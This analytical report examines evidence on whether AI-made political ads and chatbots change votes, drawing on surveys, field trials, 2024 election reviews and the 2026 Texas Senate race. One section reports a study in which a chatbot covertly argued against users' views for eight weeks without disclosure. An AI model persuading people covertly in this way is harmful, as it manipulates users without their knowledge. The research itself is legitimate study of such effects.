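Surveys show widespread suspicion of political AI. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) interviewed 1,591 American adults from 2 to 4 March, and 85% said political content created by AI was "very likely" or "likely" to spread misleading information about the elections. The share varied little by party. It was 86% among Democrats, 81% among Republicans and 88% among independents.

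The question was about the effects of AI content in general, not whether respondents expect to be misled themselves or would vote against a candidate who used AI. A Republican who enjoys AI videos of Democrats could answer "very likely" while thinking of Democratic ads. Only 26% of respondents in the same poll chose misleading information as the biggest threat to safe and accurate elections, down from 35% in January 2020, before campaigns had these tools.

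AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August. It asked whether AI would make it easier or harder to know what information about the government is true, and offered "neither" as an option. Of the respondents, 34% said harder, 22% easier and 43% neither. Marist asked about a different topic, but the contrast with its 85% shows how much such figures depend on the question.

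In the same survey, 53% said that the Republican Party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 47% said the same of the Democratic Party's. Many voters therefore already have little trust in campaign messages, so AI can't lower it much further.

#### Why dislike seldom becomes a lost vote

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) asked Americans what they thought of AI in campaigns and tested whether those opinions had consequences. In their April 2024 survey of 1,199 people, 68% saw deepfakes that attack an opponent as a violation of campaign norms, but 55% said the same of using AI to write campaign material, and 53% of using it for transcription. Much of the disapproval seems to be of AI itself, regardless of how campaigns use it.

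In June 2024 the researchers ran an experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others about deceptive uses by Republicans, and a control group read nothing. Partisans recognised their own party's behaviour as a violation of norms but did not like the party any less. Independents did not significantly change their ratings of either party. The researchers also tested whether the changes were small enough to dismiss, and concluded that no group had shifted substantially.

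This gap makes sense, partly because a survey question about AI in campaigns asks people to judge a practice, whereas a vote is a choice between candidates who also differ on taxes, immigration and abortion. Most partisans could punish their own party only by helping one they like much less. If both candidates use AI, disliking it gives voters no reason to prefer either one. Voters also can't punish AI use they don't notice, and labels appear on hardly any candidates' posts and only about a quarter of the known AI ads.

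The disapproval extended to AI development. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group. When campaigns deceive people with AI, much of the harm may therefore fall on AI companies and on campaigns that use the technology honestly.

Labels did hurt candidates in the New York experiment, but those candidates were fictional, so the label was one of the few things viewers knew about them. Opinions of the two main parties rest on years of experience, and a paragraph about AI can hardly change them. The experiment on parties also used short descriptions, which may provoke less anger than a real video would. The effect on lesser-known candidates in real elections is probably between the two.

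### The penalty in the break-even condition

A campaign gains from switching to AI when *v × e × p* is above 1. If the penalty affects only the AI items, it lowers *p*, and only among people who notice that AI was used. Suppose 40% of viewers notice a label and the ad has half its usual effect on them. The average effect then falls by 20%, and the campaign can make up for this with 25% more items, if each extra item does as well as the others.

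Producing more AI content compensates less well for lower engagement when voters blame the campaign that made it. Voters who judge a campaign by its AI ad can't easily check whether its next ad is genuine, so they may also discount the candidate's ordinary speeches, leaflets and videos. The AAPC test makes this plausible, because viewers trusted an ad made without AI less once they thought it contained some. FiftyPlusOne also argues that when voters first see a claim in a dubious AI ad, it may be harder to convince them of it later with a credible one.

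Let *H* be the votes that the campaign's ordinary content wins, *A* the votes that its AI items add, and *s* the share of the effect that the whole campaign loses. AI helps only if:

*(1 − s) × (H + A) > H*

Suppose a campaign's ordinary content wins 1,000 votes and its AI items add 50. If voters then discount all the campaign's content by 5%, it ends up with 997.5 votes, slightly fewer than without AI. If the AI items add 500 votes instead, the campaign still gains unless the discount exceeds one third.

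The detector study suggests that the typical candidate is much closer to the first case. Even if every flagged item was additional, AI raised candidates' total effect by only about 5%, before any penalty. A loss of about 5% across the campaign would cancel that gain.

No experiment described here measured *s* for a real candidate. Judging by the experiment on party favourability, it is probably near zero for a major-party nominee in a national race. It may be much larger for an unknown candidate for county office. Such candidates have the strongest reason to use AI ads, because they gain the most from cheap production, but they also have the least reputation to protect them if voters object.

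The penalty also affects the value of extra volume. If voters think less of a campaign only once, when they first learn that it uses AI, further AI items don't add to the penalty. A campaign already known for AI videos might as well make many, whereas one that has used AI for a single clip could suffer the full penalty for almost no gain.

A campaign that hides its use of AI instead risks public exposure, and the risk grows with the number of items it publishes. If each item has, say, a 1% chance of causing an exposure, the chance of at least one is 18% with 20 items and 87% with 200.

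Other campaigns bear some of the loss, as they do with automated phone calls. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people what they would do if campaigns commonly used such outreach, and the answers included ignoring or blocking the campaigns' messages.

### Doubt about what is real

When voters know that any video could be synthetic, they may also stop believing real ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarises two studies of deepfake detection in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos. Barari and colleagues found similar doubts about a real clip of Trump, although partisanship contributed to them.

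Labels can mislead in both directions. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended, but also more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images and more receptive to false claims with human-made ones. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture. Since most AI-made political content carries no label, people who take a missing label as a sign of authenticity will often be wrong.

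Constant checking is also tiring. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that prolonged vigilance can lead people to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. In AP-NORC's survey, 25% said it was easy to tell whether candidates' statements about the midterms are true, down from 36% before the 2024 election. AI can't be the only reason for the drop, because people also found it harder to get facts about registering to vote.

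Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing real recordings as fake, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend. Supporters may do it for them. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's followers suggested that a video he had posted conceding the 2020 election was a deepfake.

The main experimental evidence comes from Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants read or watched reports of real scandals and then saw an invented response attributed to the politician. Falsely calling the reports misinformation raised support for the politician more than staying silent or apologising did. This worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The experiments predate Veo 3 and Sora 2, though, and false claims may work better against video once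 voters know how easily software can produce it.

A case from Sudan shows that dismissing footage as AI-made can fail with a real audience. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined social media comments after a public figure tried this. Commenters trusted the figure's claim less than they trusted the material in a case that involved a real deepfake. The researchers counted distrust of the footage together with distrust of the story around it, so the comments may partly reflect what people already thought of those involved.

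## Field trials: how much political messages move people outside the laboratory

The estimates of *p* compare AI-made messages with human-made ones, but they don't show how many votes either kind wins. If ordinary ads hardly move anyone, cheaper ads do little for a campaign even when *p* is 1. Most of the evidence on the size of the effect comes from ads, letters and conversations that people produced without AI.

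### A single ad in a survey

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured how one ad affects people who definitely watch it. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed a new sample of Americans either current presidential campaign ads or a car insurance commercial. Respondents then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. In all, the researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people.

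The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, close to the 0.8 points for presidential ads in the Swayable archive, but the 0.7-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero even with 34,000 people. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones. Effects were similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and inside and outside the battleground states.

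Results from individual experiments varied by chance. If the researchers had published only their statistically significant results, readers would have seen a few large effects, including a gain of more than 0.4 points on the five-point scale (*Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*). A single report of a huge effect from an AI ad deserves suspicion for the same reason.

### Letters, calls and visits from real campaigns

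Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 studies, mostly field experiments, of mail, phone calls, home visits and ads:

| Type of election and timing | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
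| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means a campaign wins over about one in 800 voters it contacts late in a general election. The researchers also ran nine new studies with Working America, which canvasses door to door, and the average effect in those was also about zero.

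Contact long before an election looks more promising, but its effect fades. In one experiment in a governor's race, early television ads raised support by 5.44 points at once, but the estimated effect was −0.17 points when researchers measured again later. In another study, the estimated effect of letters fell from 3.04 points to −0.66. The later estimates are imprecise, so an effect of a couple of points could have lasted, but there is no evidence of one in either study.

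Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what else voters know. Near a general election, voters can see party labels on the ballot and have heard both sides' arguments in the news, so another leaflet adds little. Voters have no party label to go by in primaries and ballot measures, which leaves more room for persuasion. The evidence is firmer for ballot measures, since the interval for primaries includes zero.

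The opponent's replies can't explain the near-zero average, because the experiments compared individual voters in the same race, and an opponent who didn't know which voters were in which group could not have replied only to the contacted ones. When two campaigns flood a general election with messages, their efforts may therefore cancel out less than it seems, because the messages had little effect to begin with.

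These field trials give little reason to expect much from AI phone calls. The four estimates for phone calls in the last two months of general elections range from −22 to 7.5 points, each with a margin of error of ten points or more. A much more precise study of automated calls in a primary estimated an effect of 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6.

### Hundreds of ads per voter

Campaign professionals object that most field trials test a tiny dose of advertising. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking its health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered this by testing a whole advertising programme in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

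Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over the eight months before the 2020 election on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It produced 536 different ads and aimed them at voters it considered persuadable, leaving out a randomly chosen group of those voters. Facebook could match only about 60% of the targeted voters to accounts, and those it matched got an average of 754 impressions each. The 1.7 million targeted voters in the analysis therefore got roughly 770 million impressions in total.

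Average turnout didn't measurably change (−0.06 points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between these effects was statistically significant, with an interval from about 0 to 1.4.

The programme is close to the kind of campaign the volume argument is about, with hundreds of items and hundreds of showings per person, and it produced a very small change. However, ballots are secret, so the researchers could measure only turnout and would have missed any change in how people voted. Lost records also forced them to leave out voters over 55. People barely saw many of the 754 impressions. Only 53% of the video showings ran for at least two seconds with half the picture on screen, and people clicked on 1% of the promoted news stories.

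In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing ads rather than adding them. Working with Meta, they replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

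Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 132 impressions of 72 different ads. Removing the ads for other users had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation, opinions of Trump, turnout or vote choice. The results rule out changes in turnout larger than about 0.7 points, but they do not rule out a change of up to 2.7 points in the margin between Trump and Biden, which would be enough to decide a close state.

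The small effects may be largely due to who saw the ads. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's ads, while independents and undecided voters saw fewer ads than committed partisans did. About 46% of presidential ad impressions were for ads seeking donations, and only 26% were for ads meant to persuade. If campaigns use AI to make more ads of the same kind for the same lists, most of the extra ads will go to people who have already chosen a side.

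The ads could still be worth their price even if their effect was too small to detect. At the study's average price of $25.10 per thousand impressions, Allcott and colleagues could rule out only gains of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, and an earlier estimate for television is about 6 votes.

Unan et al. (2024), in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration*, ran three field trials in Britain. The ads reached many people and drew fairly high engagement, but registrations did not rise among the groups they targeted. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested Facebook and Instagram ads in Florida in 2018 by comparing votes across precincts. More than 1.1 million impressions had a very small effect on the Democratic vote share.

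### How many extra television ads make one point

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) studied more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. Campaigns buy television ads by media market, so neighbouring counties in the same state can have similar voters but see very different numbers of ads. The researchers compared such counties, and also followed each county over time, to estimate how much a 100-airing advantage in the last two months of the campaign changes a candidate's share of the two-party vote.

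The last two columns of this table are calculated from their results. The final column gives the number of Democratic airings in the average county's market in those two months.

| Office | Gain per 100 extra airings (points) | Extra airings for one point | Average Democratic airings |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 to 0.027 | 3,700 to 5,600 | 1,579 |
| Senate | 0.038 to 0.055 | 1,800 to 2,600 | 1,758 |
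| Governor | 0.055 to 0.087 | 1,100 to 1,800 | 1,779 |
| House | 0.084 to 0.091 | 1,100 to 1,200 | 449 |
| Attorney general | 0.192 to 0.260 | 380 to 520 | 305 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 to 0.352 | 280 to 300 | 88 |

A presidential candidate has to air several thousand more ads than the opponent in every market to gain one point. The actual gap averaged about 400 airings, which adds roughly a tenth of a point. In a race for state treasurer, an advantage of about 300 airings is enough to gain a point, because few voters know anything about the candidates. Money is also scarce in these races, and cheap production helps most there.

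AI could slightly widen the gap between the two sides by freeing money from production. In the earlier example of a campaign with $1,000,000, the savings paid for about 5% more showings. For a Senate candidate with 1,758 airings in a market, that would mean 88 more, adding 0.03 to 0.05 points.

Sides and colleagues also estimated that a vote costs about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. Spending on the average AI ad in the Wesleyan count was about $620,000, which would win about 3,100 votes at the Senate price if the ad worked as well as an ordinary one and the opponent didn't match the spending.

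Sides and colleagues' results are more compatible with Kalla and Broockman's than they appear. A 1,000-airing advantage in a presidential race yields about 0.2 points, well within the interval the field trials allow. Both also suggest that effects fade, since summer ads did not affect the result while those in September and October did. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns within the range of advertising they observed. A late ad may therefore be worth buying even when many others are on the air, although a 5,000-airing gap is far larger than most markets have seen.

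### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Repetition by a chatbot had a similarly small effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

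- One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without saying that it was doing so.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining participants also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month were counted as votes on a ballot proposal, the shifts were 1 point and 21 points respectively. The interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift may be zero. The 21-point shift was measured immediately after the conversation, and nobody knows how much of it would have lasted until an election.

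The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue about basic income. Four in ten users in its group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to prompt one. Users whose chatbot argued for the policy averaged 3.0 such conversations in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. The relevant sentences totalled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

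The researchers also ranked participants by how often their earlier conversations would have offered an opening for persuasion. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but opinion moved no more in the top third. The effect didn't build up across the weekly surveys either. Scattered brief mentions apparently add up to little, but three mentions in eight weeks is light repetition compared with hundreds of ads, so we can't infer the effect of a fortieth exposure from this trial.

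A campaign can show an ad to voters who have no interest in its subject, while a chatbot that hides its purpose has to wait for the user to bring up something related. An ad also takes a side openly, so viewers can discount it. But users of even this restrained chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

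Campaigns also want donations, signatures and votes from people who already agree with them. The two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both opinions and actions. Some of the 14,779 British participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Others discussed something non-political. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

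The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Effects on donations were smaller. In the experiment that offered participants a bonus, those who had talked about the petition gave about £0.08 more to the organisation behind it.

The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment. Packing the conversation with facts was effective at changing opinions but was the weakest of the eight strategies for signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

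The lack of correlation is uncertain because there were only 15 combinations, and a true correlation of about 0.5 would be compatible with the data. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to see.

A clearer difference was that opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss AI's value to a campaign that wants its own supporters to act. However, participants were paid to talk, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to a polling station.

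### How far to discount a survey result

Anyone who reads that an AI ad moved respondents by two points has to ask how much of that would survive in an election. Two comparisons give a rough answer, although they measure different things:

| Message | Effect in a survey | Effect in ordinary life | Survey effect is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television ad, presidential race | 0.7 points per viewing | 0.005 to 0.007 points per showing | 100 to 140 |
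| Chatbot argument, everyone assigned to it | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.034 | about 10 |
| Chatbot argument, only people it reached | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.068 | about 5 |

Sides and colleagues estimate that 3% to 4% of a market's audience saw each television airing in the 2012 presidential race, so 100 extra airings amount to three or four showings per person. Together those showings gain about 0.02 points, whereas one viewing in the survey by Coppock and colleagues moved vote intention by 0.7 points. The survey effect per viewing is therefore roughly 100 times as large, which is consistent with the conversion factor in the work of Hewitt and colleagues.

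Inattention, competing messages and decay all contribute to the gap. The effects of conversations seem to decay more slowly than those of ads. In a side experiment by Velez and his co-authors, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it, and about 60% of the effect on their opinions remained three weeks later.

If an ad's effect is 100 times smaller in the field than in a survey, an AI ad that gains two points in a survey gains 0.02 points per showing. Showing it once to each of a million voters would cost about $25,000 and win about 200 votes. The choice between AI-made and human-made content therefore affects few votes. If a candidate's ordinary content wins one point in an election with 100,000 voters, the 5% gain from AI estimated earlier would add 50 votes.

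### Testing AI-made ads in a real race

People made the ads in the Acronym and Facebook trials, and the chatbot in the eight-week trial argued about a policy, not a candidate. A direct test would randomly assign voters in a real race to AI-made or human-made ads. If an ordinary ad campaign moved votes by 0.7 points and AI made it 20% weaker, the difference would be 0.14 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 2 million voters in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for past behaviour. Because researchers can't see individual ballots, they would also have to survey voters or assign whole areas rather than individuals, as in the Florida trial.

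The credibility of such a test depends on who runs it as well as its size. Sellers of ads or AI tools have little reason to publish disappointing results, and even academics leave some unpublished. When Kalla and Broockman asked other researchers for unpublished work, they learned of at least five experiments that had found no effect and had never been written up. Acronym's and Working America's trials are more credible because their results were not favourable to the organisations that paid for them.

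Testing AI phone calls that urge people to vote would be easier, because public records show who voted. A campaign could detect a one-percentage-point rise in turnout with about 39,000 voters in each group, which is feasible in many congressional districts.

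## Election results: what recent cycles can and cannot show

AI's effect on an election result is hard to isolate, because nobody runs a field trial on a whole election and the result also reflects the economy, the candidates and everything the other side did. Researchers have still looked for signs of AI's influence in election results, most thoroughly in 2024.

### The reviews of 2024

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored the major elections of 2024 for viral AI disinformation and deepfakes. Its researchers confirmed 16 cases during the British general election campaign and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In the American election, they found fabricated celebrity endorsements and networks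 of bots posing as voters, according to *Lessons learned* (2025) by Stockwell, the lead researcher.

In January 2025 the same researcher told a committee of the British Parliament that the institute had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result. He gave two reasons. There was little misleading AI content compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. Also, the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the fakes reinforced existing loyalties and won over few undecided voters (Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*).

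Figures on reach support the first reason. Only one in 20 Britons recognised any of the most widely shared political deepfakes, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024). Even if one in 100 of those who did had changed their vote, which would be a remarkable success for a short clip, the fakes would have shifted only 0.05% of the national vote.

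The institute's method could detect only large effects, however. In a study published in May 2024, its researchers found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, as TechInformed reported. They looked for an effect by comparing candidates' results with their expected performance (Carter, *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*). Such expectations are often wrong: in the British election two months later, the final polls overstated Labour's lead over the Conservatives by about seven points. An error of that size would have hidden the effect of a fake that lowered a party's vote share by one point.

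Researchers also disagree about what the missing evidence means. The Abundance Institute, an American think tank that promotes new technologies, collected about 42 weeks of data before the US election, and its *Part V* reports no evidence that generative AI harmed the process or the outcome. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, think the data are too poor to support a conclusion either way. Their team at New York University tried to build a full archive of AI in American political communication but collected only 71 examples. Political consultants sent in very few. Meta's ad library shows a label on AI-made ads but omits it from the data researchers can download, so assistants had to check the ads one by one.

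Brennen and colleagues have the stronger argument here. An archive of 71 items can show what kinds of AI content existed, but failing to find an effect means little when most of the content is missing from it. The Turing researchers partly agree, since they asked for better access to platform data.

#### India and Indonesia

Campaigns in some Asian countries used AI more freely in 2024. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), a Munich Security Conference analysis, singles out Pakistan, India and Indonesia, where campaigns used AI to make audio and video messages from candidates.

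One of the few systematic counts of AI-generated content comes from India. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard persuaded several hundred WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh to share messages from their private groups. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about 1% of some 1,900 viral messages contained AI-generated material. The study covered private messages that public archives miss, but only in one state, and it did not measure whether AI content changed votes. It also left out phone calls, where Indian parties used cloned voices most heavily.

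In Indonesia, the party Golkar published a video in which a synthetic Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Soon afterwards Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, won the presidency with Golkar's support (NPR, 2024). Prabowo had led the polls for months, and his running mate was the outgoing president's son, so he had good prospects without the video.

### The Texas Senate race of 2026

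By 2026, campaigns were spending heavily on AI ads, so one of the Turing Institute's two reasons no longer held for paid advertising. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the ads' most frequent targets.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad on 11 March in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out his old posts on X. One post, from 2021, called radicalised white men the greatest domestic threat in the country, according to The Washington Times (2026). The label "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in small type that was easy to miss (The Express Tribune, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026).

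In June the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads within several days. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, checked them against what he had said. In the autumn came an ad from the campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, which Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described. The ads mixed real words with invented scenes to different degrees:

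| Ad | Sponsor | What Talarico really said or wrote | What the ad added |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: he reads his posts aloud | National Republican Senatorial Committee | The posts | The reading |
| June: he sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" in a dress | Citizens for Sanity | In 2023, that he loved the trans children who had come to the state Capitol to speak up for themselves | The song, the dress and support for changing children's gender (he opposes such surgery for minors) |
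| June: he rolls out a welcome mat at the border | Citizens for Sanity | That the border should have a welcome mat "and a lock on the door" | The scene, without the lock |
| June: two women discuss a language called "Talarico" | Citizens for Sanity | The phrase "neighbors with a uterus" | The women and their conversation |
| Autumn: he defaces a Bible with a crayon | Paxton's campaign | In 2021, that God is nonbinary and that science recognises six sexes | The Bible, the crayon and a reworded version of the remarks |

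Most of these ads start from something true, which probably made them harder to dismiss than a wholly invented scandal. It also makes the effect of the ads harder to separate from the effect of the remarks themselves. A Republican campaign could have shown the real posts or played the real recordings without any AI.

The June ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. If each impression had the same effect as one showing of an ordinary television ad in a Senate race, as estimated by Sides and colleagues, the ads would have won Paxton roughly 150 to 250 votes. More than eight million Texans voted in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterms. The vote estimate leaves out people who saw the ads on X or in news reports.

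Paxton's own campaign can't have bought much exposure for its ads in September. Ad spending in the race passed $112 million between 8 and 27 September, but his campaign spent almost nothing beyond about $800,000 in coordination with the party, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Outside groups accounted for 82.5% of the total. Any large audience for his campaign's ads in those weeks must have come mostly from unpaid posts and press coverage.

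#### Talarico's reply

Talarico made the AI ads a campaign issue. In one of his ads he walks among television sets playing the attacks, denies supporting sex-change surgery for children, and says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another ad, about data centres, carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI". Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, treats this as a general Democratic strategy to portray Republicans as a party that doesn't care about the truth.

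Polling gave Democrats some reason to expect a backlash. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation, about nine in ten called it completely unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Disclosing the use of AI did not change that view. But people who disapproved could still vote for Paxton, just as partisans in the experiment by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke disapproved and still supported their own party.

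The March and June ads against Talarico were legal because Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election. Running so early probably also weakened the ads, since the field trials found that the effect of early advertising fades.

Talarico won in November, becoming the first Democrat to win a statewide election in Texas since 1994. The backlash may have helped him, but Democrats did well across the country, and Paxton had weaknesses unrelated to AI. The Texas House impeached him in 2023 over allegations of bribery and abuse of office, although the state Senate acquitted him. Paxton lost despite heavy use of AI ads, but the result doesn't show whether he would have lost by more or less without them.

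### Cases with other endings

A single race that AI users lost can mislead as easily as one they won. The following campaigns all made conspicuous use of AI:

| Election | Who used AI | Outcome for them | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, president, 2024 | Golkar, with the synthetic Suharto | Their candidate won | He had led the polls for months |
| US president, 2024 | Three minor candidates, with chatbot versions of themselves | Lost | None was ever close to winning |
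| US president, 2024 | Donald Trump, with satirical AI pictures | Won | Many voters were unhappy with the party in power |
| New York mayor, 2025 | Andrew Cuomo, with AI video ads | Lost | He had already lost the Democratic primary to the winner |
| Texas Senate, Republican primary, 2026 | Ken Paxton and John Cornyn | Paxton won | Both sides used AI |
| Texas Senate, general election, 2026 | Paxton and outside groups | Lost | Democrats did well nationally |

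The three minor candidates were Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the Social Science Research Council notes that their chatbots brought them a lot of press coverage. Candidates who are unlikely to win risk little by experimenting and can benefit a lot from the publicity. If they adopt AI more often than favourites do, candidates who use it will lose more often than those who don't, even if it helps them.

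In the Texas Republican primary, Paxton's campaign released an AI ad of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a liberal Democrat. Cornyn's team replied with an AI ad of Paxton partying with alleged mistresses. Because both campaigns used AI ads, the result can't show whether AI helps.

The same problem arises in the May primary in northern Kentucky, where Representative Thomas Massie faced the Trump-endorsed Ed Gallrein. A super PAC called MAGA KY ran an ad in which Massie holds hands with the left-wing Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar and checks into a hotel with them. The narrator calls this betrayal of Trump "worse than adultery". The ad carried a small notice that it was AI-generated. The Washington Times reported that Massie said his opponents hoped older voters wouldn't realise it was fake.

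Massie worried about voters who took the scene literally. The ad could also have worked on viewers who knew it was staged, because its message was that he had sided with Democrats against Trump. Deepfake ads attacked Gallrein too, according to a Louisville Public Media report that Tuquero lists among her sources, so whoever won that primary was both a target and a beneficiary of AI ads. The result also doesn't show how much influence the ads had compared with Trump's endorsement, which reached far more Republicans than any single ad.

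### NPR's verdict and the Republican reply

Three weeks after the midterms, Javaid (2026) reviewed them for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told her that campaigns are still learning how to use AI and have much left to try after their heavy losses. In her radio report, *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) adds that the data AI companies gathered during this cycle will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

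The election results don't fully support the headline's verdict. Republicans lost many races in which they used AI ads, which rules out the idea that such ads can rescue a party in a bad year. But those losses are compatible with the ads each winning the usual small number of votes.

The strategists have a financial interest in their answer, because some of them will want to sell AI ads again in 2028. They could still be right, since video generators are improving quickly and the ads of 2026 were a first attempt at scale. But a campaign learns from experience only if it can tell which ads worked, and losing an election doesn't show that. The best way to learn is to test ads on randomly chosen groups, as Swayable's clients do. Better targeting would probably help only modestly, judging by the experiment in which personal information made AI models only about 5% more persuasive.

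### Why results can't settle the matter

Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, in a year when Republicans lost across the country. In all six races that Solender examined in October, Republican candidates or their allies had used AI to attack Democrats. A national swing to the Democrats would have made the side using AI look unsuccessful in all six, whatever effect the ads had.

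Comparing candidates who used AI ads with those who didn't can be misleading when one party uses them more. Suppose the national mood lowers every Republican's result by four points and AI ads raise their sponsor's result by half a point. Republicans with AI ads then do 3.5 points worse than they would have in a neutral year, while Democrats, who mostly have none, do four points better. The comparison would suggest that AI ads lose votes, even though they helped every candidate who used them.

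Comparing only Republicans with one another removes the effect of the national mood, but sponsors spend most where they expect a close race. The Republicans with AI ads are therefore mostly in competitive states, while those without them include safe incumbents. AI ads would be associated with narrow wins and losses even if nobody watched them. Comparing Democrats is hardly possible because pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for only about 18 (11%) of the 164 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by early September.

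The side without AI ads also used AI. According to Shuham, around 200 progressive campaigns used a tool that tracks chatbots' answers to voters about candidates, and Democratic fundraisers had AI draft emails within moments of breaking news. Comparing the two sides therefore cannot show how campaigns that use AI perform against campaigns that don't.

The most important thing election results cannot show is how the same campaigns would have done with ordinary ads. If Paxton's allies had not bought AI ads, they would probably have spent the same money on ordinary ones. The effect of choosing AI is the difference between what the two kinds of ads would achieve, which is much smaller than the effect of the ads as a whole. Sides and colleagues estimated that ads in Senate races cost about $200 per vote gained. At that rate, the roughly $187 million behind AI ads would have won about 935,000 votes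 if they worked as well as ordinary ads and opponents did not respond. If AI ads were 20% less persuasive, choosing them would have lost 187,000 of those votes. That is under 0.2% of the roughly 112 million votes cast in the 2022 midterms, spread over dozens of races.

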